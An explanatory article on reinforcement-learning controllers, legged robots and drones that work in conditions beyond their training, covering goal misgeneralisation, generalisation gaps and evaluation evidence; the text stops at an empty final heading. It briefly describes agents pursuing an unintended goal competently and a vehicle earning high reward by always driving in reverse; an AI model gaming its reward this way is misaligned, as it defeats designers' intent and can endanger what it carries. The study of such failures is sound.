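# Reinforcement-learning agents that work beyond what they were trained on, and how evaluators test them

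## What does it mean for an agent to exceed its training specification?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, drones, aircraft and buildings, usually in simulation, because trial and error on real hardware is slow and sometimes dangerous. Training covers a limited range of conditions, and real conditions go beyond it. Some agents still do what their designers wanted in conditions they never trained on. Others fail when a single parameter changes, and a few remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal.

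An agent exceeds its training specification when it does what its designers wanted in a condition, or by a manoeuvre, that the specification did not cover. This definition needs clarifying, because "specification" has several meanings and a condition or manoeuvre can fall outside a specification in several ways.

### Learning from reward

Take a controller for the heating in a house. Every fifteen minutes it receives an *observation*: the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the set-point, which is the temperature the occupant has chosen on the dial. It then picks an *action*, a level of boiler output. The house warms or cools, and the controller receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Let the reward here be minus the distance, in degrees, between the room and the set-point. The cycle then repeats. One run from start to finish, say a day, is an *episode*, and the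 sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*. A room that sits one degree off all day earns a return of −96, and a room half a degree off earns −48. (Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, a number below one, so that near rewards count for more than distant ones.)

The *policy* is the learned rule, today usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The agent learns only from rewards, without being told which action was correct, so it can settle on any rule that earns a high return in the episodes it trains on.

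The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Engineers call the transition function the *dynamics*. In the heating example, the dynamics are the physics of the house.

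### Training scenarios and held-out scenarios

For a long time, researchers tested a policy in the same environment they had trained it in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies did badly in slightly adjusted versions of their environment, and often failed when only the random seed for the starting position changed. To study this properly, researchers needed a model of the problem that included more than one environment.

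That model is the contextual Markov decision process. It adds a *context*, or scenario, which is a value set at the start of each episode and fixed until the episode ends. The context might be a game level's number, a friction coefficient or a particular building. It determines the reward, the dynamics, the starting states and what the agent can observe, but not the set of actions. The framework is still in use. *Before We Adapt* (2026) similarly describes context as long-term properties of the environment that stay fixed during an episode.

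A researcher can train an agent on some scenarios and hold others back for testing. Procgen, a widely used suite of arcade-style games, generates its levels from random seeds. Under its standard protocol, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and is then tested on the full range of levels. Performance in a held-out scenario counts as zero-shot generalisation if the agent gets no further training there, though a policy with memory may still adapt within the episode.

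Kirk and colleagues define the *generalisation gap* of a policy π as

GenGap(π) = R(π, training scenarios) − R(π, test scenarios)

where R is the expected return, averaged over the scenarios in each set. A small gap means that performance carried over. It does not mean that performance was good, since a policy that acts at random in both sets scores a gap of about zero. The subtraction also assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on both sides, and in heating and cooling it may not be. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), a reward of about −0.4 in a hot climate could represent control as good as −0.2 in a cool one, simply because cooling a building takes more energy than heating it. An agent that moved from the cool climate to the hot one would show a gap of 0.2 and might have lost no skill at all. Kirk and colleagues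 therefore recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

### Three things "specification" can mean

Researchers in AI safety use "specification" broadly. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) it takes in the environment that the designer provides, the reward function and the training algorithm, and the paper separates the *ideal* specification, what the designer intended, from the *design* specification, what the designer actually built. For judging whether an agent went beyond its specification, three parts matter most: the reward, the range of training scenarios, and the written requirement that says what the finished system must do. (A list of approved operating conditions, the operational design domain, often goes with the last of these.)

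The heating controller shows how the training scenarios, the written requirement and the reward formula can differ. Suppose its engineers trained it in one simulated house with the dial always at 22°C, but the written requirement is to hold any set-point between 16°C and 24°C. If an occupant turns the dial to 18°C, the controller is outside its training scenarios but well within the written requirement. The reward formula also covers this case, because it measures distance from whatever set-point the occupant chooses. If the engineers had instead written the reward as distance from 22°C, the rewards in training would have been identical, but a controller that held 18°C would be acting against its reward to do what the occupant wanted.

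A controller can also exceed the written requirement while staying within its training conditions. If the requirement stops at −5°C outdoors but the simulated winters went down to −15°C, a controller that copes with a night at −12°C has done this. It can also do something useful that it was never rewarded for, in conditions it knows well, such as switching the boiler on and off less often than the engineers expected, which reduces wear on the equipment.

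In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) distinguish requirements, reward and training scenarios using the example of a simulated delivery vehicle. The written requirements are that the vehicle reach its destination with energy to spare on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. None of these figures appears in the reward, which is positive for getting closer to the goal, with penalties of 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The training scenarios also differ from the requirements, because a training episode can last 500 timesteps even though the vehicle's energy runs out after 250.

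In 1,000 general trials the vehicle met all three requirements, reaching its goal 60.2% of the time. A separate verification team then ran 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 timesteps, over the limit. The drop in success is too small to mean much, since chance alone moves a success rate by about three points in 250 trials. The rise in unsafe time is more informative. Training had placed every object at random, so it could have included starts like these, and the vehicle fell short of its written requirement without leaving its training range. Imrie and colleagues also warn of the opposite mismatch, in which a vehicle earns an excellent reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous for whatever it is carrying.

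### What changed, and by how much

Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses a thermostat to distinguish two kinds of change. An agent trained to keep a house at 22°C and tested at 18°C faces a change of *task*, because the target temperature is different but the house behaves as before. An agent trained in a residential building and tested in an office block, with the set-point at 22°C in both, faces a change of *dynamics*, because the two buildings behave differently.

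An agent can be ready for a new goal but not for a new environment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018), the set-point moved up and then down while two kinds of learner were running. The first planned its actions using a learned model of how the building responds. It adapted quickly because a new set-point required only a new plan. The second used stored estimates of how good each action was in each situation. All of those estimates were based on the old set-point, and the set-point had moved again by the time the agent began to relearn them. In a new building, the stored estimates would have been no more reliable, and the first learner's model would also have been wrong.

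Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, identify five components that can change: the starting states, the way the agent observes the world, the way its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics, and the reward. For the heating controller, these changes might be, in the same order, a house left cold after a holiday, a sensor that reads a degree too high, a faulty link to the boiler, a new building, and a new set-point. In their experiments and in the published results they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best under every change. A claim that an agent is "robust" therefore needs to specify the change. Benchmarks cover these changes unevenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state and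 19 vary the dynamics, but none varies the reward alone, as turning the heating controller's dial does.

How far a test scenario is from the training scenarios matters, as well as how it differs from them. A test inside the training range requires *interpolation*, and one outside it requires *extrapolation*. Jeen trained agents on simulated robots whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the normal values, then tested them at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation). When two factors vary, there is a case in between. Kirk and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. They call a test with both at 0.5 *combinatorial interpolation*, because the policy has trained on each of these values but never on both together. A test with friction at 1.1 and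 gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation in both factors.

How hard a test at 18°C is depends on the temperatures the controller trained on. It is extrapolation for a controller trained only at 22°C, but interpolation for one trained at 16°C, 20°C and 24°C, where success is roughly what its designers should expect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports that its best agent kept rooms comfortable for most of a heating season while the set-points varied. This counts as going beyond training only if some of those set-points were new to the agent. Kirk and colleagues write that with standard methods there is "no reason to expect" correct behaviour at entirely unseen values, so success there needs an explanation.

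### New conditions and new behaviour

A new condition need not call for new behaviour. The controller can hold 18°C by running the boiler a little less, as it did on many mild days in training. An agent can also behave in new ways under familiar conditions. Jeen describes agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded routes, none of which need be the shortest way to the goal, and that join pieces of different routes to make a shorter one. Researchers call this *trajectory stitching*. The complete new route may not appear in the recordings, although every step of it does.

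Kirk and colleagues borrow two terms from the study of language. *Systematicity* is the recombination of known parts, as when an agent that has learned to stack blocks builds an arrangement it has not built before. *Productivity* is going past the length or size seen in training, as when the agent builds a taller stack than any it has practised. A stitched route is an example of systematicity. An observer who sees only the finished manoeuvre can easily mistake it for more than recombination, particularly since the agent may have tried a manoeuvre thousands of times in training that is new to the engineers.

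### What can happen in a new condition

If someone turns the dial to 18°C on the controller that trained only at 22°C, there are three main possibilities. The room may settle at 18°C, as intended. The boiler may switch between off and full power so that the room never settles, which is a *capability failure*. Or the controller may hold the room steadily at 22°C, which is *goal misgeneralisation*. In that case the agent is still competent, but it pursues a goal other than the intended one. The reward was correct throughout training, but because the dial was always at 22°C, "match the dial" and "hold 22°C" earned the same reward at every step, and nothing in training favoured the first over the second. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity.

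*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a guide. With its view flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When the guide visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that the second kind of failure can be worse, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad states.

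The two failures can produce the same return. A controller that holds 22°C all day with the dial at 18°C is four degrees off at each of 96 steps and scores −384. A controller that swings wildly and averages four degrees off also scores −384, so an evaluator has to look at what the agent did to distinguish them. Many real failures are mild. The climate-control agents mentioned earlier lost only hundredths of a point of reward in climates they had not trained in.

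The first outcome is still a concern, even though the room settles at 18°C and the occupant is content. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that evaluation is a form of prediction, because to call a system fit for purpose is to predict how it will perform later. Tests at 22°C could not have supported a prediction of either success or failure at 18°C, because a controller that reads the dial and one that ignores it would have produced identical results.

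A success is still evidence. A controller that holds 18°C will probably hold 20°C, though it may not do so in a different building, for the reason Wibowo and colleagues give. A measure of the ability that the new condition demands would have helped beforehand. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who can jump two metres, who we know will fail at three without watching the attempt. The heating controller needs the ability to respond to the dial, and a thermometer reading of 18°C does not establish even that, because a cold week and an undersized boiler would give the same reading.

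## Which agents have kept working in conditions they never trained on?

The best-documented successes come from legged robots and drones. Engineers train the policy in simulation and then run it without further training, in new simulated scenarios or on the real machine, so they have a record of what training contained to compare with what the robot later did. The new element may be the ground, the speed or motion of a target, or one of the robot's own movements. The evidence ranges from thousands of counted episodes in a simulator to a single gap crossing on film.

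### ANYmal in 2020

ANYmal is a four-legged research robot weighing about 44 kg. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a walking policy for it entirely in simulation, on rigid ground shaped into hills and steps. Simulators of the time could not reproduce mud, snow or undergrowth, so the policy never trained on surfaces that sank, crumbled or tangled the legs. It used recent readings of the joints and of the body's motion, with no camera or laser scanner.

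The physical robot walked through mud, sand, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water without retuning between locations. In a forest, Lee and colleagues compared the learned policy with a conventional hand-designed controller, which often failed on loose branches and in mud, so that a person had to reset the robot. They write that the learned policy "never failed in these experiments", but do not say how many runs this covers. The learned policy averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while the conventional controller averaged about 0.20 m/s on both. In vegetation, the learned policy averaged 0.25 m/s, but they give no figure for the conventional controller.

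In other tests, held indoors, the team drove the robot at a single step ten times for each step height and counted a success when both the front and the hind legs got over. They also strapped on a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, which the simulator had never included. The robot could still climb steps up to 13.4 cm, while the conventional controller could climb none. The success rates are rough because, with ten trials, each one changes the rate by ten percentage points.

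The policy also ran in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA in which robots explore underground spaces. It controlled two robots in four 60-minute missions without a failure. This is better evidence than a film of a good run, because the team could not touch the robots, even after a fall, or choose easier ground. But four missions are few, and a policy that failed in half of all missions would still complete four in a row about 6% of the time. The steep staircase on the course was also rigid, like the ground in training, so success there is weaker evidence about new kinds of ground than the forest runs are, though those runs were not counted.

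The robot's blindness also limited it in a way that more robustness would not fix. Lee and colleagues point out that it will walk off a cliff if told to.

### New ground

ANYmal walked on kinds of ground that were absent from its training. More recent studies often give numerical training limits, so readers can work out how far the robot exceeded them. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2026) describes a controller for the Unitree Go1, a small commercial quadruped. The controller trained on simulated slopes, stairs, gaps, rough ground and blocks. The gaps were at most 0.55 m wide, the stairs at most 0.25 m high and the blocks at most 0.5 m high. In later simulated runs, the robot galloped across 0.8 m gaps and 0.4 m stairs, and bounded over a 0.55 m wall. Each of those stairs was higher than the robot's usual body height,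 which was at most 0.35 m above the ground in training. On hardware, with a depth camera to map the ground ahead, the controller took a robot across a 0.7 m gap at 1 m/s.

All of these results beyond the training range are demonstrations on video. Within the training range, Bellegarda and Ijspeert sent 100 simulated robots over ten-metre courses for each terrain, difficulty and speed, and recorded how many finished. They give no such count for the 0.8 m gap. A video shows that the policy can cross, but not whether it succeeds nine times in ten or once in twenty, because teams naturally keep a take that worked. Teams also choose which conditions to show, so a reader cannot know whether the robot failed at 0.9 m or was never tested there.

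In further demonstrations, the same policy controlled heavier quadrupeds in simulation without retraining. The heaviest was the Unitree B2, which has five times the Go1's mass and is a little over twice as tall. A conventional calculation, fitted to each robot, converted the policy's foot positions into joint angles, so the policy did not have to adjust for the longer legs directly.

In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, mostly on simulated stepping stones, stairs and boxes, with some slopes, pits and rough ground. They then tested it in simulation on five new kinds of terrain: long waves, tall narrow obstacles, rougher random ground, gaps of 0.35 m and scattered pallets. They trained the policy five times from different random seeds and ran each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes per terrain. The average success rate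 was 84.6% on the training terrains and 83.1% on the new ones.

The 83.1% success rate is the share of the commanded distance that the robot covered, not the share of runs that ended well. A robot that never falls but lags behind its commanded speed also loses points. On the new terrains, falls rose from 3.3% to 5.2% of episodes, a larger change than the success rate suggests. For a rival policy that read the whole terrain map through a standard image-processing network, the success rate dropped from 81.9% to 78.5%, while falls more than doubled, from 5.4% to 13.3%. Not every new terrain was harder than the old ones. Heyrman and colleagues' own policy scored 80.2% on stepping stones, which it had trained on, and 81.0% on pallets, which it had not.

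Whether a terrain counts as new can depend on which version of a policy was running. In *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a humanoid and a later ANYmal in two stages. In the first stage, the simulated humanoid practised on square stones, pallets, beams and gaps. It could then cross pentagonal stones, single rows of stones, narrow pallets and several gaps in succession, none of which it had trained on. The second stage added those terrains to training, so when the real humanoid later walked along a single row of stones, its final policy had already trained on that type of terrain. The final policies were tested on one new terrain in simulation, an obstacle course from an earlier study. Both robots crossed it with a reported success rate of 100%, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

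In *GRoQ-LoCO*, PP, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same name to imitate recordings of expert policies, though only the experts had learned by reinforcement learning. The recordings covered flat ground and stairs, but no slopes. In simulation, the network then walked several robots up smooth and rough slopes of 25°, 30° and 40°. Five of the robots, weighing between 21 and 70 kg, passed every slope. The 13 kg Lite3 passed at 25° and 30° but failed at 40°. Each result is a single tick or cross with no count of attempts, so the failure at 40° could be a firm limit or one bad run.

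PP and colleagues also tested what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. In one version, the recordings included a robot named Stoch3 walking on flat ground and the B2 climbing stairs, but never Stoch3 on stairs. Stoch3 still climbed stairs of 13 and 17 cm, which were within the range of heights in the B2's recordings. It also climbed stairs of 21 and 25 cm, which were above that range, but failed at 29 cm.

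### Faster targets and moving ones

In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly through a series of points in the air at a required tilt, sometimes upside down. During training the points moved at random speeds of up to 2 m/s. In simulated tests the drone still usually succeeded when the points moved faster than that, though less often as their speed increased. Its success rate was 100% at 1.0 m/s, 98% at 1.6 m/s, 96% at 2.2 m/s, 92% at 2.8 m/s and 78% at 3.4 m/s. Between the slowest and fastest speeds, its average distance from the target point grew from 0.39 m to 0.63 m, and its tilt error rose from 11.5° to 16.7°.

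Han and colleagues mention 50 test flights, and the percentages fit 50 at each speed. If so, the drone succeeded in 39 of 50 flights at 3.4 m/s, and the true success rate is probably between about 65% and 87%. The sample is modest, but unlike most of the terrain results, it covers several distances from the training range. Success fell most steeply between 2.8 and 3.4 m/s, with no sharp drop just past 2 m/s.

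Those faster tests all took place in simulation. The real drone flew inverted through a gate moving at about 1.0 m/s, half the training maximum, while a motion-capture system supplied the gate's exact position. That flight is good evidence that the policy could cross the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and on real hardware. Any delay or error in sensing would matter more at 3.4 m/s, so the flight doesn't show that a real drone would succeed 78% of the time at that speed.

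In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) trained drone policies in simulation to keep an object in the centre of a camera's view and at a set distance. The object never moved during training. In the tests, it moved first from side to side and then along a helix, completing a cycle every four seconds and reaching a sideways speed of about 0.94 m/s. The evaluation used 200 episodes in each of five runs.

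The policy that performed best had trained on nearby objects first and more distant ones later. Its average reward fell 3.9%, from 87.4 with a stationary target to 84.0 on the helix, and the drone stayed in the air to the end of 97.7% of episodes. By these measures, it generalised better than a conventional controller tuned on stationary targets, which lost 15.8% of its reward and kept the drone in the air to the end of 84.9% of episodes.

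The conventional controller started from a higher reward, 102.1, and despite its larger loss it still scored slightly higher than the learned policy on the helix, at 86.0. It also held the target within the required limits for 68% of timesteps, against 42% for the learned policy. The target's motion does not fully explain the learned policy's poor aim, because the policy met the limits only 38% of the time in a separate test on stationary targets. The study is stronger evidence that the learned policy can fly safely near a moving target than that it can track one accurately.

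Jamwal and Chebrolu also added random errors to the visual measurements, though training had included none. The learned policy again stayed airborne more often, surviving 97% of episodes while the same conventional controller survived 85%. It lost 25% of its reward, compared with 39% for the controller. The whole study took place in simulation, and the simulator supplied the distance to the target.

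### New movements

When the robot ANYmal caught a front foot on a step, it lifted the foot higher and put it over the obstacle. Its front feet rose about 13 cm on flat ground and as much as 22.5 cm after a foot caught. Engineers of conventional walking controllers write such reflexes by hand, but Lee and colleagues had not specified one. The simulator was full of steps, though, so the policy had very likely caught its feet many times during training, and the reflex probably did not go beyond what it had practised.

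The same doubt applies to the humanoid in *Watch Your Step*. On a real course with a 0.55 m gap and a 0.6 m drop, both outside the training range, the robot slowed before the gap. Before the drop it slowed, lowered its body and jumped off with one foot forward to catch itself. No reward term directly encouraged these behaviors, and slowing down reduced the robot's immediate reward because it was rewarded for matching its commanded speed. Training could still have favored caution, because a fall would have ended the episode and lost the robot more reward than slowing down did.

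Heyrman and colleagues hypothesize that uncertainty about the terrain ahead made the robot slow down. Their evidence is film of the course, with the robot's speed plotted along it. They do not report how often the robot behaved this way, or whether it had already learned to slow down at the pits and stepping stones it trained on.

In a 2025 study by He and colleagues, a humanoid robot was walking along a single row of uneven stones when its commands steered it to the left. After it put its right foot down, there was no room for the left, so it hopped and landed on the next stone with its right foot again. The hop kept the robot from falling, even though the training reward penalized moments when neither foot touched the ground. This was a single filmed event, so it doesn't show how often the robot would recover in the same position.

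In Bellegarda and Ijspeert's study, a four-legged robot climbed stairs at high speed in simulation, using a gait its policy had never trained on. Four linked oscillators, rather than the policy, set the order in which the legs move, and in training they used 11 patterns found in animals. The researchers then imposed a twelfth, something like a limp, in which three legs move together and the fourth follows half a cycle behind. The policy had to find step lengths, step rates and a body height to suit it. The robot also kept going on stairs and across gaps when the researchers forced its feet to lift 0.24 m, twice the training maximum. They got the robot to walk on two legs as well, but they retrained it for that with an extra reward term, so that result does not show the agent working beyond its training.

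Some of the most useful new behaviour is recovery from failure. In *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid on about 13 minutes of human movement adapted to the robot's body, then had it practise on generated terrain. The physical robot kept trying to stand on uneven ground until it succeeded, got up after a failed jump, and freed itself after getting stuck on a ladder. The movement data included getting up from the ground but none of these specific recoveries, so part of what looks like improvisation is a known skill used at a new moment.

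The same team only demonstrated the hardware recoveries, but it measured success rates in a simulated test of new obstacle combinations. It built eight courses that joined familiar types of obstacles in new ways, such as a ladder that the robot had to climb directly from a set of pallets. Over 1,000 episodes on each course, the policy succeeded 92.5% of the time on average, against 58.8% for the closest earlier method. Only the arrangement of the obstacles was new, so this tests recombination, or systematicity. The team selected the courses itself and switched off sensor noise and delays, so the robot would probably succeed less often on a real course of the same design.

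### How far outside training?

We can easily calculate how far an agent went beyond its training when that training had a numerical limit. The table lists these cases. For the humanoid, the limit is the widest gap between stepping stones in its training.

| What changed | Training limit | Test value | Beyond the limit | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed, Han and colleagues | 2.0 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 10% | 96% success | Simulation, counted |
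| | 2.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 40% | 92% success | Simulation, counted |
| | 2.0 m/s | 3.4 m/s | 70% | 78% success | Simulation, counted |
| Wall height, Bellegarda and Ijspeert | 0.50 m | 0.55 m | 10% | Cleared | Simulation, video |
| Gap width, same robot | 0.55 m | 0.70 m | 27% | Crossed | Hardware, video |
| | 0.55 m | 0.80 m | 45% | Crossed | Simulation, video |
| Stair height, same robot | 0.25 m | 0.40 m | 60% | Climbed | Simulation, video |
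| Gap width, Heyrman and colleagues | 0.20 m | 0.35 m | 75% | 77.7% of commanded distance | Simulation, counted |
| | 0.20 m | 0.55 m | 175% | Crossed | Hardware, video |

The largest margin by which a physical robot exceeded its training conditions, 175%, is supported by video footage, while every result in the table based on counted trials comes from simulation. Hardware trials are slow and can break the robot, so the most realistic tests tend to have the fewest trials.

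Some changes can't be measured as a percentage beyond the training range. ANYmal's simulator had no setting for ground softness, so mud can't be described as a higher value of that setting. For a drone that trained on stationary targets, the maximum target speed in training was zero, so no percentage can express how far a moving target exceeds it. These conditions are *out of distribution*, meaning drawn from a different range or kind of situation than the training data, but nobody can rank them against a gap 45% wider than any in training.

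The percentage by which a robot exceeds its training limit can mislead if it ignores the robot's leg length. GRoQ-LoCO's training recordings included stairs up to 17 cm high. PP and colleagues tested five versions of the network, each trained on a different mix of recordings. With four of them, a large robot called B1 climbed 29 cm stairs, 71% above the limit. The smaller Go1 got past 17 cm with only one version, and then only to 21 cm. But B1's legs are 70 cm long and Go1's are 44 cm, so relative to leg length, 29 cm stairs are about as high for B1 as 17 cm stairs are for Go1.

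## Why can a policy handle a manoeuvre its training scenario did not contain?

When a policy copes with a new situation, part of that situation usually resembles something it already handles. The resemblance can come from the mistakes the agent made while learning, the way it observes its surroundings, the range of physics it trained with, or what it has learned about how its environment works. Feedback can also make up for a poor match. A single robot may benefit from all of these. Experiments directly support some of these explanations, while others rest mainly on geometry or mathematical proof.

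### Mistakes as practice

Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, so a simulated robot spends much of its time stumbling and leaving its route. The finished policy rarely does either, so an engineer who watches only that policy sees a small part of the situations it was trained on. ANYmal probably learned to lift a caught foot higher from this kind of experience.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) calls a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions starting in a training scenario has a non-zero probability of leading to it, even if the final policy never goes there. Every other state is *unreachable*. For the heating controller that trained with the dial at 22°C, a room at 14°C is reachable because the controller could leave the boiler off on a cold day, but a dial at 18°C is unreachable because the controller cannot turn the dial.

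If a test starts in a state the agent could have reached in training, every state that can follow is reachable too. An agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state will then do perfectly, even if it has only memorised a table of states and actions. Weltevrede and colleagues doubt that "generalisation" is the best word for this. In practice, no agent learns the best action in every reachable state, and it may have visited some of them rarely or never. The simulator's rules also limit which states are reachable. For example, a robot can't learn to get up if every training episode stops when it falls.

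Success in an unreachable state needs a further explanation, and Weltevrede and colleagues offer one using a small cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one of the four arms and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training scenarios has its own starting arm and background colour (blue, green, red or magenta). Reaching the centre ends the episode, so the agent cannot pass through it to another arm, but it can move directly between the tips of neighbouring arms. Moving right from the northern tip, for example, takes it to the eastern arm. The test uses the same starting positions on a white background, which no move in training can produce.

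The cross fits in a five-by-five grid and has eight squares besides the centre, so the four colours give 32 combinations of colour and square. The shortest routes pass through only eight of them, two for each colour. If the blue scenario starts at the top, the right move for blue on those routes is always down. A policy can therefore earn the full reward by responding to colour and ignoring position, but it then has no useful response to white. The full set of 32 combinations pairs every colour with every position, so colour doesn't predict the right move there.

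PPO, a standard algorithm, trains mostly on the situations its current policy visits, so as the policy improves, its training data narrow towards those eight combinations. Explore-Go changes this by starting each episode with a random number of exploratory moves, at most eight in this grid. The agent then treats wherever it ends up as its starting point and learns only from what follows. Over 100 training runs, plain PPO solved the training scenarios but did not reliably reach the centre on a white background. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly, but by the end it did about as well on the training scenarios and much better on the white background.

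Neither version trained on a white background. The extra states worked like *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training examples so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. The network may not ignore a colour that was absent from training, but training on all the combinations removes the main benefit of using colour.

More exploration is not always better. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, using 200 layouts for training and another 200, unreachable during training, for testing. One rival method, which kept exploring throughout training, tried a larger share of the possible moves than Explore-Go but did worse on the new layouts.

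The likely reason is that its estimates of how much reward to expect from each state were less accurate. An agent of this type estimates the value of a state partly from its estimate for the next state. An exploring agent often departs from its own policy before it learns how much reward that policy would have brought, so errors in one estimate spread to others. With Explore-Go, the agent follows its own policy after the exploratory moves and learns from the result. When Weltevrede and colleagues added the exploratory moves to the training data, both the value estimates and performance on new layouts got worse. They acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between wide coverage and accurate values.

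They also tested Explore-Go on two simulated control tasks. When the agent received the state as a short list of numbers, Explore-Go's advantage was slight and may have been due to chance. When the agent received images, the advantage was clear in one of the two tasks. This fits the explanation, since an image contains more irrelevant detail that could happen to match the right action. Most of the tasks in both papers involve reaching a place or position, so the evidence is weaker for tasks such as keeping a steady gait.

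### Turns that look the same from the drone

Suppose a drone flies through a series of gates and observes each gate's position relative to itself. At one point on its training track it is heading north, and the next gate is 10 m ahead and 5 m to the right. On a new track it is heading east, and the next gate is again 10 m ahead and 5 m to the right. The two moves look different on a map, but the drone's policy receives the same input, and the same response works. If the engineers had given the policy map coordinates instead, the new gate's coordinates would have been an unfamiliar input.

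A left-hand turn is harder. If the training track ran clockwise, every gate was to the right of the one before. A gate 5 m to the left makes the second number −5. The policy would probably have received some negative values in training, because a drone that turns too far to the right has the gate on its left and must turn back. But those were small corrections, which are a different manoeuvre from a full left turn at speed.

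Mirror symmetry can help here. Let M(s) be the mirror image of a situation s, and N(a) the mirror image of an action a. If the dynamics and the reward are unchanged by mirroring, then

if a is a best action in s, N(a) is a best action in M(s).

For the drone, M reverses the sign of sideways position, sideways speed, roll and yaw, and leaves height and forward speed unchanged. N turns "roll 20° to the right" into "roll 20° to the left".

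This holds for the best possible policy, but an ordinary neural network does not have the symmetry built in. Training on right-hand turns fits the network's output for gates on the right, but does not ensure that its output for gates on the left is the mirror image. Engineers have to supply the symmetry, either by adding mirrored copies of the training data or by designing a network whose output is mirrored whenever its input is. They can also convert each left turn into a right turn before the policy receives it, then mirror the resulting action.

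Mirroring produces the wrong actions when the machine or its surroundings are asymmetric. A weak motor on one side, a steady crosswind or a rule to keep to the right would each make the best left turn different from a mirrored right turn.

A relative observation is also less likely to match one from training when it includes more. Suppose there are ten kinds of turn. A policy that observes only the next gate needs to have practised ten cases. If it observes the next two gates, so that it can set up one turn while finishing another, there are 100 possible pairs, and a seven-gate lap contains at most seven of them. This may partly explain why drone policies trained on a single track can fail on another.

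An exact match may not be necessary, though. Weltevrede and colleagues discuss an argument by Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu that a neural network can turn two different inputs into similar internal representations. A state the agent could never have reached may then produce nearly the same internal signals as one it has practised, and so lead to the same action.

The choice of observations can also rule out some failures. Suppose the heating controller receives only the outdoor temperature and the difference between the set-point and the room temperature. A room at 15°C with a set-point of 18°C then gives the same 3°C difference as a room at 19°C with a set-point of 22°C. The controller cannot have learned to hold 22°C regardless of the set-point, because it reads neither the set-point nor the room temperature directly. But a house at 18°C loses heat more slowly than one at 22°C, so the boiler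 output that held the room at 22°C in training is slightly too high at 18°C.

### Correcting errors as they arise

In that house, the room drifts above 18°C, the difference turns negative, and the controller lowers the boiler output. The policy only has to adjust the output in the right direction and by roughly the right amount, so it doesn't need the correct output for 18°C in advance.

How rough the response can be is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the wind pushes a drone 10 cm away from its intended line at every step, and the policy moves it back by a fraction k of its current distance from the line, e. Then

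e(next) = (1 − k) × e + 10.

With k = 1, the drone settles 10 cm from the line. If a heavy load reduces each command to 60% of its usual effect, k falls to 0.6 and the drone settles about 17 cm from the line. Every correction is 40% too weak, but the drone stays on course. If it replayed a fixed series of commands recorded in still air, it would drift 10 cm at each step and be 5 m off after 50 steps.

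The correction works as long as k is between 0 and 2. If each command has 2.2 times its usual effect, every step multiplies the error by −1.2, so the drone swings from side to side, further each time. A delay between observing and acting narrows the safe range. Feedback also needs time to work, so it helps little when a single bad step ends the episode, as at the edge of a cliff.

Some of the drone results fit this account. Jamwal and Chebrolu's conventional controller had no learned policy and was tuned on stationary targets, yet it usually kept the drone in the air when the target moved. In the equation above, the remaining error is 10/k, so it grows in proportion to the disturbance. When the gates in Han and colleagues' tests moved 3.4 times as fast, the drone's average miss was only 1.6 times as large. Lag behind the target therefore cannot explain the whole error, and some of it must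 have been present at any speed.

### Working out the current physics

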